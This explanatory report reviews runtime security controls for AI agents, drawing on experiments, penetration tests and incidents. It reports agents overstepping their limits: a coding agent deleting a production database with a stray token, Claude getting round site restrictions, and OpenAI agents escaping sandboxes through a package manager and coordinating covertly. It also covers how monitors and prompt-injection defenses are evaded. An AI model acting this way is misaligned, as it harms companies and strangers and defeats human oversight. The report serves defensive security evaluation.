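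Omega treats the cloud operator as a possible attacker, which OpenShell's container version can't do because the operator controls the kernel beneath it. But Bodea and colleagues assume that the hardware works correctly, and they exclude physical attacks and side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing. They also assume that a component that passes attestation will keep behaving as measured. A hostile ticket that arrives after attestation changes neither the measured software nor the agent's fingerprint, so only Omega's policy checks can limit what the agent does after reading it.

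If those checks permit a refund to the wrong customer, the refund goes through and Omega's tamper-evident log accurately records it. Sharma acknowledges the same limit in EHV, where a harmful action that fits the grammar would run and enter the audit trail "with a clean compliance record".

Li and colleagues' monitor on scientific supercomputers, which they call "behavioral attestation," checks what an agent does after it starts. Software on each machine monitors the agent's system calls and sends signed evidence to a central verifier, which can slow down, suspend or end the agent's job. When the software sent evidence every second, the median time to detect an attack was under a second. That may be fast enough to interrupt the theft of a large dataset, but a payment service could complete a $95 refund before the verifier responds.

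## Experiments and outside security tests

Proofs and attestation describe the software around an agent. Researchers test what happens when a model works inside that software by giving agents the same tasks with and without runtime enforcement and comparing the results. Professional testers attack a finished product and report how far they got.

### What an experiment has to measure

Many experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated bank accounts, travel bookings, Slack messages and office files. Some tasks are clean, and others include text planted by an attacker. *AGENTCAP* (2026), which tests a system of narrow permissions, covers 97 clean tasks and 949 attacked ones, plus 1,054 attacked cases from InjecAgent, a similar benchmark. It measures how often the agent completes clean tasks, how often it completes the user's task during an attack, and how often it does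 what the attacker wants.

How many legitimate tasks a platform completes matters as much as how many attacks succeed, because a platform that refused everything would stop every attack. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a cautious system that completed none of 108 legitimate tasks outright, although it produced a draft in 36. The system still accepted some attacks, including ones that raised the amount of a transaction. With a system like this, the retailer's staff would have to finish every refund themselves, and the company might still overpay.

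### Rules in the prompt and rules outside the model

The retailer can put its $100 limit in the agent's prompt or enforce it elsewhere. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) compares similar options. When Claude Sonnet 5 did not know the policy, it broke the rules in 98.5% of cases designed to provoke a violation. With the policy in its prompt, the rate fell to 14.8%, but the model also refused 8.8% of legitimate requests. A separate guard, trained to judge proposed actions, let 8.2% of violations through. On cases unlike the guard's training data, the rates were 13.2% for the prompt and 7.9% for the guard.

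The comparison is uneven because the guard was tested on a fixed set of proposals, while the prompted agent chose its own actions. Even so, the prompt clearly prevented a large share of violations. Neither result is good enough for payments. A guard that misses 8% of violations would let through about 80 of every 1,000 attempts to exceed the refund limit, while a fixed rule on the amount would block every attempt that reached the enforcement point.

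*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests fixed rules of this kind. In its scenario, an agent with access to top-secret merger plans reads a message that poses as an approved audit. GPT-4.1-mini sent the plans to the attacker despite written instructions not to leak data. When software outside the model checked each call against the plans' classification, it blocked all nine attempts to email outsiders in five trials. The agent completed the legitimate version of the task every time. Average running time rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, partly because the agent called the model more often after a refusal.

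Five trials would be weak evidence that a guard model works, since it might classify the sixth message differently, but they are stronger evidence for a fixed rule, which gives the same answer to the same call. However, one scenario can't show whether the rules cover every route by which data could leave.

*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports a much larger set of experiments, with 16,135 runs. Enforcement reduced attack success by a factor of 4.5. To measure false refusals, the researchers ran 50 legitimate tasks on each of five models, and the enforcer halted four of the 250 runs. The plans in all four halted runs contained cautious phrases, such as a reminder to verify the user's permission, which the enforcer misclassified as a safety problem.

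*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, reports two more results. The Open Agent Passport, which checks tool calls before they run, cut the attack success rate from 74.6% to zero under a strict policy. Agent-Sentry compares an agent's actions with patterns from its past runs. It stopped 94.3% of the attacks that succeeded without it and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs.

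### False alarms at the retailer's scale

Most companies receive far more honest requests than attacks, so a small rate of false refusals can affect more people than the attacks do. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded AgentDojo runs in which general monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of legitimate runs. The table applies the 29.3% rate and rates from other experiments to a day when the retailer's agent handles 400 honest refund requests.

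| Control | Effect on attacks or violations | Legitimate requests blocked or flagged | Same rate on 400 refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* | Success cut by a factor of 4.5 | 1.6% | 6 |
| Agent-Sentry, as Rashidi reports | 94.3% stopped | 4.9% | 20 |
| Policy in the prompt, in *AgentPolicyForge* | Violations cut from 98.5% to 14.8% | 8.8% | 35 |
| General monitoring rules, in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* | 70.1% flagged | 29.3% | 117 |

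The table shows how much staff time each error rate could take, but it can't be used to rank the controls because the experiments used different tasks, models and attacks. If the retailer also received four hostile tickets that day, its staff would see about five false alarms for every attack caught with Agent-Sentry's rates. With the general rules, they would see about 40 for every attack caught, enough to encourage them to approve actions without checking.

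An extra six seconds of delay matters little for support tickets, though it could annoy someone talking to an agent by phone.

### Effects on mistakes

These experiments mostly test attacks, but checks can also catch an agent's own mistakes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses a benchmark whose tools accept calls that break the stated policy. A wrong call can silently change the records so that the agent can no longer complete its task. In some conditions, fixed checks before each call raised the completion rate by blocking such changes. For example, if the software refuses to cancel the wrong order, the agent can still find the right one. Once an order is cancelled, the retailer may be unable to restore it.

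Permission checks help less when an agent does something it is allowed to do but nobody requested. The refund agent, for instance, might use its email tool to send every customer with a late parcel an apology the company never approved. Rashidi describes a benchmark of these "overeager" actions, with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs on four agent products. Claude Code took no such actions when the prompt stated the limits of the task, but the rate rose to 17.1% when researchers removed that statement. None of the access-control papers in the review tests whether its controls would have stopped these actions.

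### Combining several checks

A platform that runs several checks on one action needs a rule for combining their results. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, compared three such rules in a failure-injection study, deliberately inserting faults. In each of 174 cases, a coding agent proposed to write a file. Half the cases contained a fault, such as a write outside the permitted area, a password in the code or a change that disabled a test, and the other half were harmless cases of the same kinds.

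One rule refuses the write if any required check fails. Another adds up weighted warnings, where each warning *m* is 0 or 1 and has a weight *w*, and refuses the write when

*w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + *w*₃*m*₃ ≥ *τ*

A basic permission check looks only at the declared file path and the format of the change.

| Rule | Faulty writes allowed, of 87 | Harmless writes refused, of 87 |
|---|---|---|
| Every required check must pass | 7 at first, 0 after corrections | 3 at first, 2 after corrections |
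| Weighted score with example settings | 80 | 0 |
| Basic permission check | 62 | 0 |

The example settings, taken from a vendor's documentation, are weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold *τ* of 0.6, so no single warning can reach the threshold. If the retailer gave a weight of 0.45 to "this order belongs to another customer", a refund to a stranger would go through unless a second warning appeared. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 fixes this, because any one warning is then enough to block the refund. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no warnings like these, the score and the stricter rule make identical decisions exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight.

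The zero in the table is less impressive than it looks, because Zabolotnii had changed the checks in response to the seven failures on the same cases. For a fairer test, OpenAI's Codex wrote 124 new cases without seeing the checks. The strict rule allowed 35 of 79 faulty writes and refused one of 45 harmless ones. Some of those 35 resulted from flaws in the test, such as obviously fake passwords or faults the checks were never meant to cover. Without them, the rule allowed 16 of 62, or 26%. The low-threshold score allowed the same writes, because no way of combining checks can catch a fault that none of them detects.

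No language model ran during these tests, so they measure the decision rules, not agents' behavior. In another test, with 72 proposed actions in a code-merging workflow, Zabolotnii's complete design made the same decisions as a conventional system that followed the same policy. Zabolotnii concludes that the studies "establish neither deployed safety nor cross-domain effectiveness".

Khan and Syed have not yet tested Agent-ZTA, their model for chains of agents. They propose testing it against a system that checks each request on its own, with the same permissions and tools in both. They acknowledge that they would need a direct comparison to show any advantage over a well-configured system that already considers the whole chain. Zabolotnii's result is a reason to run that comparison first.

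### Prototypes and shipped products

Most of the controls in these experiments are research prototypes that their own developers tested. *Agent libOS* (2026) reports that its runtime completed all 33 tasks safely, with no unauthorized effects and no false denials among 119 recorded effects. But the tasks followed scripted plans instead of a live model's choices, and the paper warns that the figures "do not estimate open-world agent risk".

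*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) is another prototype, built on OpenShell, a platform that companies can already use. It moves OpenShell's supervisor into a separate confidential virtual machine. From there, the supervisor can keep enforcing network and file rules even if an attacker controls the agent's entire machine. On a development board, file access and short messages lost less than 15% of their speed, while network bandwidth fell by half or more. The design does not guarantee protection against misuse of services the agent is authorized to use.

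*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) adds a new control layer to existing open-source agent software. On OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant, all eight attacks failed with each of two models. With Gemma 4, the control layer blocked five attacks and the model refused three. With DeepSeek's model, the layer blocked one and the model refused seven, so that result is mostly evidence about the model.

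A buyer needs this breakdown because the model may change while the platform stays. *AGENTCAP* addresses this by testing two models that differ in how easily attacks fool them. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, recommends varying the model, harness and runtime separately, and assessing security controls and task completion together.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examines deployed products. It runs command-line agents in fresh containers, all on the same model, to find out whether code enforces each limit or the prompt merely states it. The researchers selected the mechanisms to test, so the 13 experiments can show that a product lacks a check but not what share of products do.

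None of these experiments measures attack success on AgentCore, Tanzu or OpenShell as shipped to customers. Red Hat's trial of OpenShell and a microVM comes closest, but it used only two attacks.

### What researchers rarely measure together

That trial is also unusual because it compared isolation with network rules. Rashidi found five papers on isolation and six on access control, but none compares the two approaches on a shared benchmark. A company that can afford only one improvement can't tell from these papers whether a stronger sandbox or stricter permissions would prevent more harm. Rashidi's search was not exhaustive, so it may have missed such a comparison.

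Researchers also tend to test their defenses against attacks they wrote themselves. One project in the review instead collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had published on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists had gaps, depending on the kind of gap. None of the isolation or access-control papers tests its defense against that project's cases. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) does follow a fixed AgentDojo experiment with an adaptive one on 24 new tasks and three more models, and it also tests its controls on unmodified MCP servers.

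The access-control papers assume that the policy is correct, but gaps in real lists of forbidden commands suggest that it often isn't. A realistic experiment for the retailer would have several of its developers write the refund rules in an afternoon, then test those rules. Testing with an expert's policy shows how well a platform can work, but a busy team may get much less protection from the same product.

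### IBM's penetration tests

In a penetration test, people attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on proprietary agent products. One product diagnosed and fixed bugs reported on GitHub. The other let users build and publish their own agents, with tools that could run code.

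In both cases the testers ran arbitrary commands on the systems that hosted the agents and found internal data or credentials they could access. The table pairs the main weaknesses with the controls Eykholt and colleagues recommend.

| Weakness | Recommended control |
|---|---|
| Agents ran code with excessive privileges and open network access | A sandbox with few permissions and a list of approved destinations |
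| Lists of allowed and forbidden commands missed dangerous uses | Detailed rules that consider the user, the data, the tool and the task |
| Text from outsiders could steer the agent's tools | Screening of inputs and outputs, and validation of each tool request |
| Existing monitoring did not flag the agent's harmful actions | Logs of the agent's reasoning and actions, not only of its network and system activity |

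Monitoring failed because the commands came from internal services that were implicitly trusted, and zero trust aims to remove such trust. Human approval also failed. The GitHub assistant's developers said that users who submitted a bug report to it were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", but those users could not see everything the agent would read.

The findings support the basic design of runtime platforms, which include versions of most of these controls. The findings are weaker evidence that the platforms work, because the tested products lacked the controls or had poor versions of them. Repeating the attacks after the developers had added a sandbox and network rules would provide stronger evidence.

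Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's design as of February 2026. It had many protections, including container sandboxes and lists of approved users and tools, but its main session ran outside the sandbox by default, usually with the user's own privileges. Its permissions applied at four levels with complicated priority rules, so users could easily weaken them by accident. The researchers therefore want ready-made sandboxes that developers can add without being security experts, which is close to what Broadcom, Amazon and NVIDIA offer.

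Rashidi reports that contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, also demonstrated vulnerabilities in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Entries had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use, and persuading a model to produce forbidden text did not count. The strongest models can now find such weaknesses themselves. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task of SandboxEscapeBench, a set of containers with deliberate flaws.

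### AgentCore's Code Interpreter

Code Interpreter, part of Amazon's AgentCore, runs code for an agent, for instance to analyze a spreadsheet. According to the security company BeyondTrust (2026), AWS advertised the service's Sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, reproduced an AWS setup screen with a similar claim. BeyondTrust found that the mode did not block all outbound communication, so code inside it could exchange data with an attacker's server.

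They told AWS on September 1, 2025, and AWS reproduced the problem three days later. AWS released a fix on November 1 but withdrew it, citing "other factors". On December 23, it said it would change its description of Sandbox mode instead. BeyondTrust published the finding on March 16, 2026. AWS responded that its services were "operating as expected", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported that the company regarded the behavior as intended.

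AWS closed the gap on April 15, 30 days after publication and 226 days after the first report. The timing suggests that publicity influenced the decision, although AWS may already have been working on another fix. Until AWS changed the documentation's wording, customers who read it carefully would still have believed the mode blocked all outside traffic.

BeyondTrust says data can no longer leave by this route. Sandbox mode still isn't fully isolated, and in May 2026 AWS described it as offering "limited external network access", including to Amazon's S3 storage service. Customers who want complete control over traffic have to use another mode and configure the network themselves.

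AWS has since disclosed two flaws in the software library that developers use to control Code Interpreter. Both affected a function that installs packages and could let a user run unintended commands inside the sandbox. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), published in June, attributes the first flaw to an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), published five weeks later, describes the second, which affects library versions before 1.18.1.

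BeyondTrust praised the microVM that separates one customer's code from another's. The failure was in the network rules, and its effect depended on the permissions each customer had given the service. The case therefore disproves Amazon's original claim about network access, but it does not show that AgentCore's other protections were weak.

It also doesn't show that any customer lost data, because the researchers stole only sample files they had created. OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, nevertheless classifies the case as an incident. The entry's notes on two of its source news articles label it a hazard instead, because nobody had reported actual harm. A count based on the entry's main label would include a break-in that happened only in a demonstration.

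A successful attack in a test proves that a control can fail under the stated conditions. Estimating how often companies suffer harm also requires knowing how many used Sandbox mode, what permissions they gave it and how many attackers tried to exploit the flaw. The retailer's refund agent would not have been at risk from this flaw because it has no tool for running code. A company could have lost all its stored data if it let an agent with access to that data run code on files from strangers.

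## Single incidents examined in detail

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. A report of such an incident is most useful to a buyer if it covers what authority the agent held, what it did, which runtime control would have blocked the action, and which controls would have allowed it.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes.

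PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data. The agent looked for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single command. In nine seconds, the command deleted the production database and the backups in the same volume. When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model can produce a plausible explanation after the fact, so this reply is weak evidence of what led to the command.

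Published accounts differ on which credential the agent used, but the two companies' own statements are consistent. Crane says PocketOS created the token to add and remove custom web domains through Railway's command-line tool. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes a long-lived token on the user's machine with account-wide access, "the maximum access possible". The token had far more access than managing domains required, and nobody had given it to the agent.

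PocketOS and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", with no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab listed tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment within a project, but conceded that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious.

Even a token limited to a single environment might not have helped. Custom domains usually point to the live service, so PocketOS would probably have chosen a production token, which could still have deleted the production volume. A safe token would have allowed only domain changes. On Abdelwahab's list, only OAuth has such detailed permissions, and Railway offers it for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

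| Control | Would it have refused the deletion? |
|---|---|
| Safety rules in the prompt | No; the agent had such rules and went ahead |
| Container or microVM | No, if the token and a connection to Railway were inside |
| File rules like OpenShell's | Yes, if the token was outside the folders the agent could read |
| List of approved network addresses | Yes, unless the staging work required Railway's API |
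| Rule on a request's method and path | No, if the agent could use the API at all, because additions and deletions go to the same path |
| Check on the command inside the request | Yes, if a rule forbade deleting volumes |
| Policy at a tool gateway | No, unless network rules also blocked direct requests to Railway |
| Human approval | Perhaps; the command identified the volume only by an ID, so a person might also have taken it for staging |

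The agent afterwards quoted a rule that forbids destructive git commands, which act on a project's code and history, unless the user asks for them. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover a command to Railway, so it has the same kind of gap as the published lists of forbidden commands in Rashidi's review. Crane concludes that enforcement belongs in the token system, the API gateway and the software that carries out deletions.

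Railway recommends its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. With those tools, Abdelwahab writes, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue." But PocketOS's agent had bypassed Railway's safer interfaces by calling the API directly, and it could have done the same with the MCP server installed. To prevent this, PocketOS would also have had to remove the old token from the disk or block direct API calls.

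Railway's other remedy works whichever route an agent takes. Customers already had 48 hours to undo deletions made through its dashboard, but its API deleted volumes at once. The API now waits 48 hours too. The delay wouldn't have blocked the agent's command, but PocketOS could have reversed it within minutes. A payment service that held large refunds for an hour would protect the retailer similarly.

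The harm turned out to be smaller than the permanent loss of three months' data that Crane's first post suggested. He wrote that post about 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS was working from a three-month-old backup and its customers were reconstructing bookings from payment records and emails. Tom's Hardware quotes a later post, dated April 27, in which Crane said Railway had recovered the data. According to Abdelwahab, the backups had only looked unavailable, and Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, puts the disruption at 30 hours, although Crane was still waiting for an answer from Railway at that point.

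### A television season and an unconfirmed agent

PocketOS's agent used a credential that nobody had assigned to it. Credential controls offer less protection when an agent has legitimate access but picks the wrong target, as appeared to happen at a Swedish television production in October 2026.

Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, relayed a claim by the newspaper Aftonbladet's unnamed sources that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige* after a production company gave it access to the server holding the season. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about an AI agent.

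Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed on the day it appeared. A day later, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* speculated that the agent's job might have included managing files. It also reported that TV4 blamed "the human factor".

The available evidence doesn't support the claim that an AI agent deleted a Swedish reality TV series. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4's investigation found human error and no AI involvement. TV4 has a reputation to protect, but its program director spoke on the record, while the people who blamed an agent did not. The raw footage survived, but having to edit it again pushed the launch into 2027.

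Even if the sources had been right, the reports would provide little evidence about runtime controls, because none identifies the agent, its permissions or the command it ran. According to all of them, nobody could restore the edit, which TV4 attributes to a failed backup. A working backup would have limited the damage whether a person or an agent had deleted the files.

### Anthropic's October disclosure

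On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by Claude. In one, Claude used ordinary web access to submit a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Public forms usually accept entries from anyone, so an agent may need no special credential to submit one.

Anthropic did not name the organizations and withheld many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The table therefore compares controls with each kind of action, and the result could differ in a particular case.

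| What Claude did | Control that could refuse it | Control that would let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | A list of approved addresses that leaves out the server | A microVM, which protects the machine Claude runs on but not other people's servers |
| Submitted a sensitive form | A rule that allows reading pages but not sending data, or human approval | A list of approved addresses that includes the site |
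| Worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee | A rule that limits Claude to particular pages | A store for Anthropic's own credentials, since the data belonged to someone else |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool | A network rule that checks each connection, including the one a short link leads to | A filter that examines only the address Claude enters |

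A link shortener can defeat a check inside a tool because the tool checks one address while the traffic ends up at another. OpenShell's supervisor sits in the path of the traffic, so it would check the second connection as well. This would not help if the link service fetched the page itself and returned the contents, because the supervisor could then check only the connection to the approved service.

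Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and that it has notified each agency. The company is assessing its own product, but the agencies can compare its account with their own records.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. Without that access, none of the four actions could reach a real website. But the measure doesn't cover internal use, where some of the cases arose. The retailer couldn't cut live access because its refund agent has to reach the payment service. Its closest substitute is a short list of approved services with rules for each.

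### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, during tests of how well its models could exploit software flaws. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes the company calling this an "unprecedented cyber incident". An internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was responsible for most of the activity.

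According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran in sandboxes without internet access. They could install software through an internal package manager, which could reach the internet. The agents exploited flaws in the package manager to send requests to the internet and to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

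While looking for answers to their test, they found Hugging Face users' credentials publicly exposed online. They used these credentials and other flaws to take control of Hugging Face servers and obtain a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI had granted the agents very little authority, but they got the package manager, which had more, to act for them. This is another case of the confused deputy problem. A deny-by-default network would have allowed the first step because the package manager was an approved destination. A rule that allowed downloads but blocked uploads could have made it harder for the agents to exchange messages. To block the agents' route to the internet, OpenAI would also have had to restrict the package manager's own connection.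 A credential store at OpenAI wouldn't have protected the Hugging Face logins, which were already public.

One agent questioned in its written reasoning whether it should run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the shared message board, and the first agent treated this as authorization. An approval is only useful if it comes through a channel that agents cannot write to.

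OpenAI also missed early signs. In late May, an internal team saw forbidden internet access and messages between agents, but the leaders who handled a package manager outage in July did not know how significant this was. A security alert led to an investigation on July 19, nine days after an agent found the Hugging Face credentials and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

OpenAI argues that safeguards it already used elsewhere would have made a difference:

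- In an evaluation it built after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold under ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt.
- Its automatic reviewer, which checks proposed actions, flagged many of the dangerous ones when OpenAI ran it on records of the incident.
- Its current monitor of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

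The 100-fold figure measures the combined effect of the harness and the prompt, so it doesn't show how much protection came from software outside the model. A reduction of that size also leaves some risk in a large test. If 1,000 runs would have led to a compromise without it, ten still would, and a single agent could pass its discovery to the others.

The claim about the monitor also calls for caution. OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor for its review of old records. If the current version includes those improvements, it has an advantage on this incident that it wouldn't have on a new one.

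A limit on model use might have ended many of the runs early. Most of the activity came from agents that used extremely large amounts of reasoning, and most of these agents already had the correct answer. They kept going because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade it. Usage quotas like Broadcom's could stop an agent that keeps looking for a way around an obstacle, but they could also interrupt legitimate long jobs.

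NVIDIA's claim that its platform could have prevented the break-in is plausible but unproven, because OpenAI's account includes no test of OpenShell or Sentry. Agents on OpenShell would also have needed permission to reach a package manager, and the result would have depended on how narrow that permission was. OpenAI had tested its own sandbox before the incident, but the agents got past it using previously unknown flaws. NVIDIA's Sentry adds a check on separate hardware that might have caught the unusual traffic.

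### How far laboratory tests resemble enterprise use

OpenAI asked its agents to exploit software and switched off safeguards that its customers get. It also gave them tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face break-in. The retailer's agent works on ordinary tickets and can pass difficult ones to an employee.

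Anthropic's more serious incidents also happened in cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

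Anthropic reasonably argues that such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. However, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, so the false description of the environment doesn't fully explain the model's actions.

The circumstances around the agents were more ordinary. Many companies let coding agents install packages from an internal server, and any company can misconfigure a network or leave a credential in a file. PocketOS's agent was not told to attack anything, but when it met an obstacle, it searched for a credential and used it on a system outside its task. OpenAI's agents did much the same on a far larger scale.

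The speed of these actions affects which controls are useful. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster response to attempts to escape a test environment, in which a classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This works only if the classifier recognizes the attempt. A classifier trained to spot escapes might not flag the PocketOS deletion, because the agent sent a valid command with a valid token.

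### Why a case gives no rate

One well-documented case is enough to establish that a system can fail in a particular way. The PocketOS incident shows that an agent that finds a powerful token can turn a small problem in staging into the loss of a production database. A company can search its own machines for such tokens even if it does not know how often agents use them.

Crane lists several other reports of destructive actions by Cursor and calls them a pattern, but we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tasks Cursor completed safely. Which cases become known also depends on whether someone has a reason to publish them. If a network rule had blocked the command to Railway, PocketOS would probably have had only a log entry and no reason to publish anything.

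According to The Next Web, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts from its records and found four cases in which models reached the open internet. That is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts may have involved no comparable opportunity. Anthropic's first review, in July, covered about 141,000 evaluation records, and dividing the same four cases by that number would give a rate roughly 3,400 times as high.

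The count of four is also uncertain because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four separate runs, which a researcher could count as one incident or four. All the cases came from evaluations built by the same partner, so a single setup error may account for several of them. The retailer can't use either rate to predict what its refund agent will do, because that agent has a different task and permissions.

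## Collections of incidents and what they say about prevention

Researchers can compare many incidents to look for recurring causes. Some also judge from each report whether a given control would have prevented the harm, a method called counterfactual coding. The earlier tables of controls for PocketOS and the laboratory incidents used this method on a few cases.

Five collections of incidents are relevant to runtime platforms. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sorts incidents by cause and rebuilds many of them with a system called ROGUE-AI. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) judges whether runtime controls would have prevented each of 52 incidents. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reviews 22 cases in which agents went beyond their approved limits. *The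 Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 disclosures but does not measure prevention. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) presents 188 cases and was published for Cyera, which sells security products for data and AI agents.

| Collection | Which cases count | Sources | Coders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | An agent's action through a tool caused harm or served an attacker; first reported January 2025 to October 2026 | Web searches, checked against the most detailed source available | Two AI models; a third settled disagreements | κ of 0.65 to 0.88, depending on the question |
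| Ng and colleagues | Publicly reported safety incidents with agents or language models, March 2016 to January 2026 | Papers, security disclosures, news, incident and vulnerability databases | The researchers | None reported |
| Bouke | An agent caused or attempted an effect outside its approved scope, January 2025 to September 2026 | Reports by developers, evaluators and public bodies | One person, then a second working blind | κ of 0.33 to 0.74 on three questions; none on how the boundary failed |
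| Kumar and colleagues | Agent-related failures, attacks and security tests disclosed from 2022 to September 2026 | 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records | One curator, then a reviewer who could see the labels | None, because the review was not independent |
| Halamish and Tokarev | Harm from companies' AI systems, September 2023 to May 2026 | 7,246 records from incident databases, the press and online forums | Claude Opus 4.7, then manual review | None reported |

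Cohen's kappa, written κ, takes the share of cases on which two coders agree, *p*ₒ, and corrects it for the share on which they would agree by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Bouke's coders judged whether each agent could have finished its task within its limits. They agreed on 55% of cases, but κ was only 0.33 because chance alone would have produced about 33% agreement. Almost all their disagreements were over whether the report contained enough information to judge.

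### Most reported harm had no attacker

Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents and verified 244, after correcting details in 76. They rejected the Swedish television case because the broadcaster's investigation contradicted it. They then kept the 199 incidents in which the agent's own choice caused the harm and which they could reproduce without training a model. Of these, 72 caused harm outside tests and demonstrations.

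Only two of the 72 incidents were prompt injections, and 62 involved no attacker at all. In 23, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as a database, folder, recipient or amount. In 21, the cause was unchecked authority, where the agent took a high-impact step that a human process would have limited or required someone to confirm. For example, coding agents published internal screenshots under employees' accounts. In another ten, the agent went beyond the scope of its task to reach a goal, and in seven it broke an explicit instruction.

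By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products were prompt injections. This difference suggests that experiments with planted text miss much of the harm that users report. Kumar and colleagues found the same gap when they compared their records with the InjecAgent benchmark. All 1,054 benchmark cases involve an attacker, but 92 of the incidents they recorded did not, and 87 of those caused real harm. None of this proves that real attacks are rare, because researchers look for them, while a company that loses data to one may never identify the cause.

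The exact counts are less certain than the pattern. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna relabeled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, it agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 but chose the same cause in only 55. The coders could also use "unchecked authority" only when no other cause fit. Its definition already mentions a missing confirmation or limit, so citing its 21 cases as proof that the agents lacked confirmation or limits would be partly circular.

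In Cyera's set, Halamish and Tokarev count 65 incidents of deleted data or code among 137 with "real-world damage". Data loss was also the most common harm in the 72 incidents. Both collections draw on public reports and share some cases, so they are not independent evidence.

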